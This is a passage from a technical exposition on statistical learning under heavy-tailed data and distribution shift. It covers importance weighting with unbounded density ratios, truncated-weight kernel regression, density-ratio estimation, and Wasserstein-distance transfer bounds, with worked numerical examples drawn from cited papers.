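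Practitioners also truncate during training by clipping gradients, which limits the size of each update so that a single data point cannot move the model far. According to *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data*, heavy tails can make optimisation harder as datasets grow, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain extreme samples that dominate training.

### What no estimator can do

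With a moment of order p below 2, the median-of-means still has only logarithmic dependence on δ, but its error shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), no faster than that of the plain average. Devroye and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Let M be the p-th central moment, E|X − E X|^p. For any estimator, any n above 5 and any δ between 2e^(−n/4) and 1/2, there is a distribution with that moment for which the error exceeds

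M^(1/p) · (log(2/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

with probability at least δ. At p = 1.5, the guarantee for the median-of-means is larger than this by a factor of about 18, so the two agree in their dependence on both n and δ, and only the constant is open.

The argument uses two distributions that both give zero with probability 1 − η, where η = log(2/δ)/(2n), and otherwise give c and −c respectively. A sample then consists entirely of zeros with probability of about √(δ/2), which is well above δ when δ is small. Such a sample is equally likely under both distributions, but their means differ by 2ηc, so any estimate from it is wrong by at least ηc for one of them. The moment condition allows c to be about (M/η)^(1/p), which makes the error of order M^(1/p) η^((p−1)/p). For losses, which cannot be negative, the first distribution can be compared with a loss that is always zero, which halves the lower bound.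 As p approaches 1, the exponent of η tends to zero, so a finite mean alone gives convergence but no rate that holds for all distributions.

Hoeffding's proof requires the loss to be bounded. A uniform rate of this kind does not, but it does require a finite moment of order above 1. A better estimator changes how the error depends on δ but does not remove this moment requirement.

The median-of-means also cannot make an infinite risk finite. For the cubic predictor on Pareto inputs of index 5, whose squared loss has tail index 5/6, it returns a finite number for every sample. But the typical block average grows like m^0.2 with block size m, so blocks 1,000 times as large make the estimate about 4 times as large. A fixed cap or a Huber loss gives a stable estimate, but of the mean of a modified loss.

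These methods also cannot correct for a shift between distributions, because they all estimate the risk under the distribution that produced the sample. For the loss y², a perfect estimator returns 1.67 even if the target is the top tenth of the source, where the risk is about 4.2. Robustness can make the problem worse, since a truncated mean that drops every loss above 2.5 discards almost exactly the region that contains all the target's data.

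## Reweighting source data to estimate target loss

Importance weighting corrects for such a shift by multiplying each source loss by the density ratio w. With z₁, …, z_n drawn from the source P, the estimate of the target risk is

R̂_w(f) = (1/n) Σ w(z_i) ℓ(f, z_i).

### Unbiased, at a price in variance

Each term has expectation E_P[wℓ] = R_Q(f), so the estimate is unbiased, with no moment condition beyond a finite target risk. The variance is

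Var(R̂_w) = (E_P[w²ℓ²] − R_Q(f)²) / n,

so it is finite only if the product of weight and loss has a finite second moment. Using one factor of w to change the distribution gives E_P[w²ℓ²] = E_Q[wℓ²], which shows that squared losses count most at target points that the source rarely produces.

In the running example, with loss y², a Pareto source of index 5 and its top tenth as the target, E_P[w²ℓ²] is about 316. The true target risk is 4.2, and the reweighted estimate from 1,000 source points has a standard error of 0.55, compared with 0.12 for 1,000 target points. Matching that precision takes about 21 times as many source points. A factor of 10 arises because only about 100 of the 1,000 source points fall in the top tenth, and the rest arises because that number varies from sample to sample.

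Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes the second source of error. In this example the estimate becomes the plain average of the losses in the top tenth, with a standard error of about 0.37. Normalising the weights generally adds some bias, and for large n the variance of the estimate is roughly E_P[w²(ℓ − R_Q)²]/n. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) summarises the loss of information by the effective sample size n/E_P[w²], which is 100 here.

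### Bounded losses and unbounded weights

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then E_P[w²ℓ²] is at most E_P[w²], or 1 + χ²(Q‖P), and the condition falls on the weights alone. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, built their guarantees on this. (They write P for the target and Q for the source, the reverse of the notation here.) Hölder's inequality gives them a sharper version for any α ≥ 1:

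E_P[w²ℓ²] ≤ (E_P[w^(α+1)])^(1/α) · R_Q(f)^(1−1/α).

With α = 1, this is the bound just stated. If higher moments of the weight are finite, the bound gains a factor that shrinks as the risk does. With a finite third moment, for example, this factor is 0.1 for a model with a target risk of 0.01.

Suppose first that the weights never exceed some number B. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the weighted losses, but it gives a margin proportional to B. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, does much better. For a single model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

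R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2B log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

Suppose a region has probability 0.0001 under the source and 0.01 under the target, and the two distributions are proportional elsewhere. The largest weight is 100, but E_P[w²] is only about 2. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.36 and Bernstein's is 0.054. Hoeffding's is useless here because the loss cannot exceed 1.

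For a single model, the term with B is unnecessary. Weighted losses are non-negative, so the one-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues applies to them. With p = 2, its bound is exactly the last term of Bernstein's bound. The margin in the example falls to 0.034 and would be the same if the weights had no upper limit.

Covering a whole class of models takes more work. For a loss between 0 and 1, weights that are never zero and have a finite second moment, and a class of pseudo-dimension d, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the class satisfies

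R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) · √(E_P[w²]) · ( (d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8).

The exponent 3/8 is an artefact of a simplification in the paper. At this rate, halving the margin takes about 6.3 times the data, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth, identifies the simplification. The proof yields a margin proportional to ε√(1 − ½ log ε), with ε of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. To get a formula that is easy to solve for ε, the paper replaces this expression with the larger ε^(3/4), which gives n^(−3/8) up to logarithms. No exponent above 3/4 works for all ε up to 1, but the obstacle lies near ε = 1, where the bound is uninformative anyway. For small ε, the original expression exceeds ε only by a logarithmic factor. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri remark that a less readable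 version of their bound converges faster, and the 2013 bounds of Cortes and colleagues, applied to the weighted loss, give n^(−1/2) up to logarithms under the same second-moment condition.

The second moment of the weights is harder to dismiss. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show that if the weights are bounded by B and have variance at least B²/n, and the class contains a model whose loss is always 1, then with a fixed positive probability the largest gap in the class is at least √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)). But their proof depends on the weights being unnormalised. When the loss is always 1, the unnormalised estimate is the average weight, which differs from 1 by chance, while normalised weights would give exactly 1. For losses that vary, the second moment affects both kinds of estimate.

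All these upper bounds on the risk depend only logarithmically on δ, but Metelli and colleagues need a lower bound on a reward. They use trajectories recorded under one control policy to estimate the reward that a different policy would earn, and want to be sure that the true reward is not much lower than the estimate. A rare large weight inflates the estimate, so the heavy tail now produces the errors that the guarantee must limit. Their bound uses a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality and allows a shortfall of √((1 − δ) E_P[w²]/(δn)) for rewards of size at most 1. With n = 10,000, E_P[w²] = 2 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.45, whereas the margin for an upper bound on a risk is 0.053. A median-of-means estimator would restore the logarithmic dependence on δ.

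### Light-tailed data, heavy-tailed weights

Two normal distributions are enough to produce weights with a power-law tail. Let the source have mean 0 and variance s², and the target mean 0 and a larger variance t². Then

w(x) = (s/t) · exp( (x²/2)(1/s² − 1/t²) ).

The weight grows like the exponential of x², and the source density falls like the exponential of −x²/(2s²). Their competition decides which moments exist. The integral for E_P[w^k] contains exp(−(x²/2)(1/s² − k(1/s² − 1/t²))), so it converges only if

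k < t²/(t² − s²).

Up to a logarithmic factor, Pr(w > u) falls like a power of u with exactly this index. The second moment, when finite, is s²/(t√(2s² − t²)). For a source variance of 1:

| Target variance t² | Weight moments finite below order | E_P[w²] | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 1.9 | 2.11 | 2.29 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4/3 | infinite | 0.81 |

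The variance of the weights becomes infinite at t² = 2. (Metelli and colleagues print the condition for a finite second moment as t < 2s, but the calculation gives t < √2·s, in agreement with Cortes, Mansour and Mohri.)

Beyond this threshold the estimate still converges for a bounded loss, at a rate given by the previous section's results. When a variable has tail index κ between 1 and 2, the error of its sample average shrinks like n^(−(κ−1)/κ), up to logarithms, and here (κ − 1)/κ equals s²/t². At t² = 4 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times the data. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri discuss a target with ten times the source's standard deviation, where the largest weight in a sample is of order n^0.99. The rate is then n^(−0.01), and halving the error would take 2^100 times the data. A million source draws will typically not reach much beyond 5 in absolute value, but 62%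 of the target's mass lies there, so a model whose loss is always 1 would typically get an estimated risk of about 0.4 instead of 1.

If the target is narrower than the source, the weight never exceeds s/t and the difficulty disappears. Equal variances with different means give an intermediate case, in which the weight is unbounded but has finite moments of every order. For a shift of μ, the weight is exp(μx/s² − μ²/(2s²)), which is log-normal under the source and has second moment exp(μ²/s²). The example in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* has a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which gives a second moment of 1.0025. A theorem that assumes bounded weights does not cover even this pair, although the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. At a shift of 3 standard deviations, the second moment is about 8,100, so a sample of a million has an effective size of about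 120.

Adding dimensions has a similar effect. When the coordinates are independent, the weight is a product of one-dimensional weights, and each of its moments is the product of the corresponding one-dimensional moments. With t² = 1.5 in each of 50 coordinates, the moments below order 3 are still finite, but the second moment is about 1,300, compared with 1.15 for a single coordinate.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri trained classifiers on either side of the threshold. Source and target were each an even mixture of two normal distributions in the plane, with one centre in common and the other different. Points inside the unit circle were positive, all others were negative, and the available classifiers were lines tangent to the circle. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the weights had finite moments up to order 2.3, and importance weighting found a good classifier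 fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the weights had finite moments only up to order 1.1. The error then stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points, and results varied widely over the 40 runs. Both outcomes match the calculation, but the target is also much more spread out relative to the source in the second case, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the moment condition from the general difficulty of the shift.

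### When the loss grows as well

With an unbounded loss, a finite second moment of the weights is no longer enough. Let the source be Pareto with index a, the target Pareto with index b, both with minimum 1, and let the loss be x^q. The weight is (b/a)x^(a−b). The target risk is

R_Q = ∫₁^∞ x^q · b x^(−b−1) dx = b/(b − q), finite only if b > q.

For the second moment of the weighted loss, the powers of x combine to

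E_P[w²ℓ²] = (b²/a) ∫₁^∞ x^(a−2b+2q−1) dx = (b²/a) / (2(b − q) − a), finite only if a < 2(b − q).

With a = 5, b = 3 and q = 2, the target risk is 3. The weights have second moment 1.8, so they pass the test of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, and the loss has a finite variance of 20/9 under the source. But the second condition fails, because it requires a < 2. The weighted loss is 0.6x⁴, which has tail index 5/4, a mean of 3 and infinite variance. Its second moment is infinite even though the weight and the loss each have a finite one, because both are large at the same points. Guaranteeing a finite second moment for the product with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would require a finite fourth moment of each.

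The error in this example shrinks like n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times the data. Reweighting is only partly to blame, since the loss has tail index 1.5 under the target and even a target sample would need 8 times the data. The next table separates the two effects:

| Source a | Target b | Growth q | Target risk | Variance with target data | Variance with weighted source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
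| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5/3 | 20/9 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 5/3 | 20/9 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5/3 | 20/9 | infinite |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | infinite | infinite |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | infinite | undefined | undefined |

In the first three rows only the source changes, and a lighter source tail makes the estimate worse. With a = 7 the source has a lighter tail than the target and its own average loss has a smaller variance, but it produces too few of the large values that dominate the target risk. With a = 3 the weight falls exactly as fast as the loss rises, so the weighted loss is 5/3 at every point and a single observation gives the target risk without error. This is the ideal case in importance sampling, where one chooses a source density proportional to the target density times the loss. In transfer problems, however, the source is usually given, and the loss changes with the model.

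The weighted average can converge even when the condition a < 2(b − q) fails. When b > q, the weighted loss has a finite moment of some order above 1, so the slower rates of the previous section apply.

### Truncated weights and kernel regression

Capping the weights limits the damage that any one point can do. Replace w by w_τ = min(w, τ), and suppose that E_P[w²] ≤ V² and the loss is at most 1. Then:

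- The bias is at most E_P[w; w > τ], where the notation means the part of the expectation with w > τ, and this is at most V²/τ.
- The standard error is at most V/√n.
- A single observation contributes at most τ/n to the average.

At τ = V√n, all three equal V/√n. The cap hardly changes the order of the variance, which was already finite. It helps with the third quantity, because exponential inequalities require each term to be bounded.

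In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) use this cap to train a model. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs x differs between source and target but the distribution of the outcome y given x does not. The weight then depends on x alone. They aim to estimate the regression function f*(x) = E[y | x], and they measure error under the target as E_Q[(f̂ − f*)²].

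They fit functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions built from a similarity function called a kernel. The space has a norm that is larger for rougher functions, and kernel ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared norm. If the kernel has rank D, the functions are linear combinations of D fixed functions φ₁, …, φ_D, as in linear or polynomial regression. The analysis assumes that these fixed functions are orthonormal under the target distribution.

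If the density ratio never exceeds B, no weighting is necessary. Any squared error has a source expectation of at least 1/B times its target expectation, so the source data carry some information in every direction that matters to the target. With a rank-D kernel, plain kernel ridge regression has a target error of order σ²BD log n/n, where σ² measures the noise. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better than order σ²BD/n over all such pairs of distributions. With a richer kernel, whose eigenvalues fall like 1/j², minimising the training error over functions of norm at most 1 can fail. When B grows like n^(2/3), the worst-case error of this method does not shrink, while kernel ridge regression, which penalises the norm instead of capping it, has error of order n^(−2/9) up to logarithms. The constrained method can fail because the best fit under the source can lie far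 from the best fit under the target. Kernel ridge regression avoids this failure because it can choose functions with a norm well above that of f*.

For unbounded ratios with E_P[w²] ≤ V², they multiply each squared error by the truncated weight, with τ = V√n, before adding the penalty. For a rank-D kernel this gives a target error of order

σ² V² D log³n / n

with high probability. A short argument for the finite-rank case shows where the assumptions enter. Truncated weights do not shift the target of the regression. Since they depend only on x, f* still minimises the expected weighted loss, and the only danger is that the cap hides errors in regions of large weight. For an error function h = f − f*, the hidden part is

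E_P[(w − w_τ) h²] ≤ (V²/τ) · max h² ≤ (V/√n) · D · E_Q[h²].

The last step uses the assumption that |φ_j| ≤ 1 for every j to bound the maximum of h² by D times its target average. Once n is above 4D²V², the cap removes at most half of the target error. The main term comes from the noise. In each of the D directions, the average of the product of w_τ, φ_j and the noise has variance at most σ²V²/n, again because |φ_j| ≤ 1, and summing over the directions gives σ²V²D/n.

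The near-optimality follows from the lower bound for bounded ratios. If w never exceeds B, then E_P[w²] = E_Q[w] ≤ B, so the pairs of distributions with second moment at most V² include all those whose ratio is at most B = V². For these pairs the lower bound is already of order σ²V²D/n, which matches the upper bound up to a factor of log³n.

Ma and colleagues note that the earlier analysis by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri would give a rate of only √(V²D/n). For V² = 2, D = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.045 instead of 0.002. The rates differ partly because the earlier theorem bounds the gap between estimated and true risk for every model in a class, whatever the true function is, while the later one assumes that f* belongs to the class. Near f*, the squared error grows only with the square of the distance from it.

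This theorem allows heavy tails only in the weights. The kernel is bounded, so every function in the space is bounded. The φ_j are also bounded, and the noise is sub-Gaussian. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are bounded on any domain, but in linear regression on unbounded inputs φ_j(x) is proportional to x_j. The noise term then involves E_P[w²x_j²], so the moments of weight and data have to be considered together, as in the Pareto calculation. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extend the truncated estimator to other convex losses. They assume that the inputs lie in a compact set, and their conditions cover squared loss only for bounded outcomes. Huber loss and the check loss of quantile regression meet the same smoothness condition with unbounded outcomes, because their slopes stay bounded as the error grows.

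Capping the weights does not always help in practice. In the classification experiment of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, at the milder of the two shifts, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They suggest that capping helps less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. Sorting the points by weight into quantile groups and giving each point its group's average weight worked better, and converged faster than using the exact weights. For any weights u used in place of the exact weights w, the bias is E_P[(w − u)ℓ] and the variance depends on E_P[u²ℓ²], so the number of groups sets the compromise between exact weights and no weighting.

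Covariate shift can also be measured by Kpotufe and Martinet's transfer exponent, which compares the probabilities that the source and target give to small balls. The exponent is at most γ if the source gives every ball of radius r around a target point at least a constant times r^γ times the target's probability. Ma and colleagues point out that a finite second moment and a finite transfer exponent don't imply each other, and that for normal distributions with the same mean but different scales, the transfer exponent can be infinite while the second moment is finite. If the source has variance 1 and the target 1.5, the second moment is 1.15, but the ratio of source to target probability in a ball of fixed radius tends to zero as the ball moves away from the centre. The transfer exponent can also be finite when the second moment is infinite. If the source has density 2x on the interval from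 0 to 1 and the target is uniform there, the transfer exponent is 1, but E_P[w²] is the integral of 1/(2x), which is infinite.

### Estimating an unbounded ratio

The results so far assume that the weights are known. Usually, one has only unlabelled inputs from both distributions and must estimate the ratio from them. Most theory of such estimates assumes that the ratio is bounded, but two recent papers drop this assumption.

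Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, fit neural networks by least squares. The squared distance from a candidate g to the true ratio is

E_P[(w − g)²] = E_P[w²] + E_P[g²] − 2E_Q[g].

The first term does not depend on g, and sample averages can replace the other two, so one can minimise the distance without observing w. The networks' outputs are capped slightly above log n. If the ratio has smoothness β and the inputs have d dimensions, the expected squared error under both the source and the target is of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the standard rate for estimating a smooth function. With β = 2, the rate is n^(−1/2) in 4 dimensions and n^(−1/6) in 20, so halving the squared error in 20 dimensions takes about 64 times as much data.

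The guarantee requires a strong tail condition. Under the source, both the ratio and the largest coordinate of the input must be sub-exponential, meaning they have a finite exponential moment, and the ratio may grow at most polynomially in x. A second estimator, based on logistic regression, needs the same condition for 1/w as well. An exponential source with a Gamma(2, 1) target meets the condition on w, since w(x) = x. Xu and colleagues point out that normal distributions with different means do not, because their ratio is log-normal. A wider normal target, whose weights have a power-law tail, is even further from meeting it, as are the Pareto pairs.

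Weighting may not be worthwhile when the weights are sub-exponential. If the model is trained on N labelled source points, weights above a constant times log N contribute almost nothing, so Xu and colleagues can bound an unweighted estimator's target error by log N times its source error, plus a small remainder. They extend this to ratios with only a finite second moment, provided that the inputs have light tails. If the ratio grows at most like a power m of the input's size and the inputs are sub-exponential, the factor is (log N)^m. If the ratio grows exponentially and the inputs are sub-Gaussian, as with the normal distributions with shifted means, the factor is exp(c√(log N)), which grows more slowly than any positive power of N. In their simulations, the unweighted estimator sometimes beat weighted ones, even when those used the true ratio.

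These results apply when the unweighted estimator converges to the true function. If no model in the class matches the true function, as when one fits a straight line to a curve, the best fit under the source differs from the best fit under the target, and more source data will not remove this difference.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, allow power-law weights. Kernel methods with a bounded kernel can represent only bounded functions, so they first estimate a bounded substitute, the density of the target relative to a mixture of both distributions:

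φ = w / (αw + 1 − α), with 0 < α < 1.

The relative ratio φ never exceeds 1/α. Capping the estimate of φ at the value that corresponds to a weight of D, then converting it with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ), gives an estimated weight between 0 and D.

The inversion is the delicate step because a small error in φ near its upper limit becomes a large error in w. With α = 1/2, the limit is 2, and weights of 9, 99 and 999 correspond to φ = 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998. Raising the estimate from 1.98 to 1.981 changes the weight from 99 to about 104. In general, the inversion magnifies errors by a factor of up to about D².

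Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio has a finite moment of some order m > 2 under the source. The inputs lie in a compact set, and a parameter ι ≥ 1/2 describes how smooth φ is relative to the kernel. The error in φ is then of order n^(−r₀), where r₀ = ι/(2ι + 1) lies between 1/4 and 1/2. With their choice of cap, D = n^(2r₀/m), the error in w is of order

n^(−r₀(1 − 4/m)).

This bound shrinks only if m > 4, although the stated assumption is m > 2. The stricter requirement comes from the choice of cap, not from the three-step method itself. The magnified error in φ is of order D² n^(−r₀), and by the moment condition, the error from ignoring weights above D is of order D^(−(m−2)/2). Setting the two equal gives a smaller cap, D = n^(2r₀/(m+2)), and an error of order n^(−r₀(m−2)/(m+2)), which shrinks for every m > 2. At m = 3, this error is of order n^(−r₀/5), while the published bound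 grows with n.

The estimated weights then enter a kernel regression on labelled source data, whose noise must have exponentially decaying tails. If the ratio has finite moments of every order, the regression's convergence rate comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rate for known weights, provided that the size of each unlabelled sample grows at least like the number of labelled points raised to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). At the lowest smoothness the theorem allows, ι = 1/2, that power is 2, so 10,000 labelled points would require 100 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, leaving constants aside. At ι = 1, they would require a million.

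## Bounding the transfer gap by the distance data must be moved

Reweighting needs a density ratio, so it fails when the target puts mass where the source has none. Suppose every house price in the source is a whole number of dollars and every target price is one cent higher. The two distributions do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2 and the KL divergence is infinite, yet the absolute error of any fixed model changes by at most a cent. Wasserstein distances measure how far the data have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Transfer bounds based on them avoid the density ratio but require conditions on the slope of the loss and the moments of the data.

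### Moving one distribution onto another

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution for a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z has distribution P and Z′ has distribution Q. It describes a plan for moving mass, because it specifies where the mass at each source point goes. The Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan,

W_p(P, Q) = inf (E|Z − Z′|^p)^(1/p),

where the infimum runs over all couplings. It is finite if both distributions have finite p-th moments, and it never decreases as p grows.

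Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence on the grey levels of an image that has lost some contrast. They measure how far this low-contrast image is from the original and from a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so it ranks the dark version as closer. The order-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, which reverses the ranking. Restoring the contrast shifts pixels by relatively few grey levels, whereas darkening the image shifts many of them a long way. The KL divergence misses this difference because it compares frequencies level by level and ignores how far apart the levels are.

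A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if |ℓ(f, z′) − ℓ(f, z)| ≤ L|z′ − z| for all data points. In that case, any coupling gives

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| = |E[ℓ(f, Z′) − ℓ(f, Z)]| ≤ L · E|Z′ − Z|,

and the cheapest coupling turns the right-hand side into L · W_1(P, Q). The proof needs only finite first moments. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W_1 is also the largest difference in expectation over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, so no smaller distance could work for every such loss.

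For a linear model with coefficients θ, the absolute error has Lipschitz constant √(1 + |θ|²). A guarantee for a whole class of models therefore needs a limit on how steep they can be. The 0–1 loss has no Lipschitz constant, since it jumps at the decision boundary. Moving all the data a tiny distance across the boundary can raise the error rate from 0 to 1.

### Losses whose slope grows

Squared loss is not Lipschitz on unbounded data either, because its slope grows with the error. Suppose that for some q > 1 the slope of the loss at z is at most L(1 + |z|^(q−1)), which implies growth order q. Every point on the segment from z to z′ has norm at most the larger of |z| and |z′|, so

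|ℓ(f, z′) − ℓ(f, z)| ≤ L |z′ − z| · (1 + |z|^(q−1) + |z′|^(q−1)).

Now take expectations under the coupling that is cheapest for order q, and apply Hölder's inequality with exponents q and q/(q − 1). The first factor becomes W_q, and the powers q − 1 in the second become q-th moments:

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ L · W_q(P, Q) · (1 + (E_P|Z|^q)^((q−1)/q) + (E_Q|Z|^q)^((q−1)/q)).

The bound contains a moment of the target, which is awkward when the target is what we know least about. For the loss |z|^q, that moment is the very risk we want to bound. The triangle inequality removes it:

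(E_Q|Z|^q)^(1/q) ≤ (E_P|Z|^q)^(1/q) + W_q(P, Q).

A finite q-th moment of the source and a finite W_q are therefore enough.

In the running example, with loss y² and a Pareto source of index 5, the top tenth has the same distribution as 1.585 times the source variable. On a line, the optimal transport plan keeps the points in order, so here it multiplies every value by 1.585. W_2 is therefore 0.585 · √(5/3), or about 0.755, and the triangle inequality bounds the target risk by (1.291 + 0.755)² = 4.19, which equals the true risk. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound with the density ratio was 7.1. For a normal source and target with mean 0 and variances 1 and 2, where the chi-squared divergence is infinite, W_2 is √2 − 1 and the bound again equals the target risk, 2. The bound is tight in both examples because the target is a rescaled copy of the source, and it is usually looser for other shifts.

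### Why the order has to match the growth

The smaller distance W_1 cannot replace the order-2 distance W_2 for squared loss, because the expected loss can change a lot even when W_1 is small. If all the probability starts at 0 and one millionth of it moves to the point 10,000, W_1 is only 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 0.01, but the expected value of z² rises from 0 to 10⁻⁶ × 10⁸ = 100. W_2 is much larger than W_1 here, at √100 = 10.

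In general, moving mass ε from 0 to a point at distance D gives

W_p = ε^(1/p) · D, and a rise in E|Z|^q of ε · D^q.

If q > p, choose an exponent r strictly between them and set ε = D^(−r). As D grows, W_p^p = D^(p−r) tends to zero while the expected loss rises by D^(q−r), which tends to infinity. No function of W_p can therefore bound the transfer gap for a loss that grows faster than |z|^p. Light tails in the source do not help, because the damage comes from a target that the distance fails to rule out. (A small KL divergence can also coexist with an infinite rise in squared loss, as the Pareto pair with indices 5 and 1.5 showed.)

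Gao and Kleywegt cite the general fact behind the example, that W_p tends to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly and their p-th moments converge. Moments of order higher than p can still diverge.

One repair is to assume a bound on a still higher moment of both distributions. For the coupling that is cheapest for order 1, Hölder's inequality gives

W_2² ≤ W_1^(2/3) · (E|Z − Z′|⁴)^(1/3).

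If both fourth moments stay below a fixed constant, a small W_1 implies a small W_2 and therefore a small gap in squared loss. In the far-point example, the fourth moment is 10¹⁰ and both sides of the inequality equal 100.

### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model whose risk is lowest under the least favourable target within a given distance. For a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, the worst-case risk of f is

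V(f) = sup { R_Q(f) : W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ }.

In practice the centre P is usually the training sample. If the loss grows faster than |z|^p in some direction, the far-point construction produces targets inside the ball with arbitrarily large risk. V(f) is then infinite for every positive radius, however well behaved P is. If this happens for every model, the criterion cannot be used to choose between them.

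A dual problem shows when the worst case is finite and gives its value. Let λ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of transport cost, and define

φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of [ℓ(f, z′) − λ|z′ − z|^p],

the highest loss obtainable by moving a point away from z, net of the price. For any coupling, ℓ(f, Z′) ≤ φ_λ(Z) + λ|Z′ − Z|^p. Taking expectations for each Q in the ball, and then the best λ, gives

V(f) ≤ inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P[φ_λ(Z)] }.

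Gao and Kleywegt prove that the two sides are equal under a mild continuity condition. Finiteness depends on what they call the growth rate,

κ = lim sup (ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f, z₀)) / |z − z₀|^p as z moves away from a fixed point z₀.

If κ is infinite, φ_λ is infinite at every point for every λ, and so is the worst case. The growth condition rules this out by requiring κ to be finite. Then, for any λ above κ, φ_λ(z) is at most a constant times 1 + |z|^p, so its expectation is finite under the moment condition that the source has a finite p-th moment. Gao and Kleywegt therefore advise choosing an order p at least as high as the growth order of the loss.

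For loss z² and p = 2 on the real line, the calculation is short. When λ > 1, φ_λ(z) = λz²/(λ − 1). Writing m for E_P[Z²], the best price is λ = 1 + √m/ρ, and the worst-case risk is

V = (√m + ρ)².

With m = 5/3 and ρ = 0.755 this is 4.19, so the top tenth of the source is a worst-case target at that distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the counterpart for linear regression when only the inputs can move. The worst-case risk is then (√R_P + ρ‖θ‖)², so protecting against the shift amounts to penalising large coefficients.

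With p = 1 and the same loss, no λ is large enough, since z′² eventually exceeds λ|z′ − z| as |z′| grows. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use this fact to argue that requiring a Lipschitz loss is a mild assumption. It is mild only if the order-1 ball is fixed in advance, because squared loss has a finite worst case over an order-2 ball. Restricting the data to |z| ≤ B also makes the order-1 worst case finite, but not necessarily small. Around a point mass at 0, it equals ρB for any ρ up to B. With B = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, that is 100, as in the far-point example.

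In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026), a learner updates its decision after each observation, while an adversary picks a distribution from a Wasserstein ball around the data seen so far. The paper assumes the matching condition, namely that the data have a finite p-th moment and the absolute loss is at most g(1 + |z|^p) for some constant g, which makes the worst case finite.

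For p = 1 they also require either a bounded data space or a loss whose upward growth has some order below 1. This ensures that some distribution in the ball attains the worst-case risk, which can be finite without being attained. For example, take the loss √(1 + z²) and a ball of radius ρ centred on a point mass at 0. Moving mass ρ/D to distance D brings the risk closer to 1 + ρ as D increases, but no distribution in the ball reaches 1 + ρ, because the slope of the loss is below 1 everywhere.

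They also assume that the loss is the largest of finitely many functions that are concave in the data, which is more restrictive than the growth condition. A concave function lies below a straight line, so the loss can grow upwards at most linearly, whatever p is. This excludes squared loss on unbounded data. With this assumption, their version of the Hölder argument needs the average slope under only one of the two distributions. In their experiments, the demand index was scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the growth condition held automatically. On bike-rental data, the robust method had a higher worst-case expected profit than ordinary training (0.309 versus 0.194) and a slightly lower mean profit (0.485 versus 0.497).

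### A distance built from the growth condition

Instead of matching a transport distance to the growth of the loss, one can put the growth condition into the distance itself. Aminian, Szpruch and Cohen do this in *Understanding Transfer Learning via Mean-field Analysis*. The growth-class distance of order p is

G_p(P, Q) = sup |E_P[g(Z)] − E_Q[g(Z)]|,

where g ranges over continuously differentiable functions with 0 ≤ g(z) ≤ 1 + |z|^p. Since both expectations are non-negative, their difference is at most the larger of 1 + E_P|Z|^p and 1 + E_Q|Z|^p, so finite p-th moments make the distance finite. The transfer bound follows from the definition. If the loss is continuously differentiable in z and at most C(1 + |z|^q), then ℓ/C is one of the functions g, and the transfer gap is at most C · G_q(P, Q).

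The difference is largest when g is close to 1 + |z|^p where one distribution has more mass than the other, and close to zero elsewhere. The growth-class distance is thus a total variation distance that gives more weight to points far from the origin. For a loss between 0 and M, a constant weight M is enough, and the bound becomes M times the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Aminian and colleagues note this simplification.

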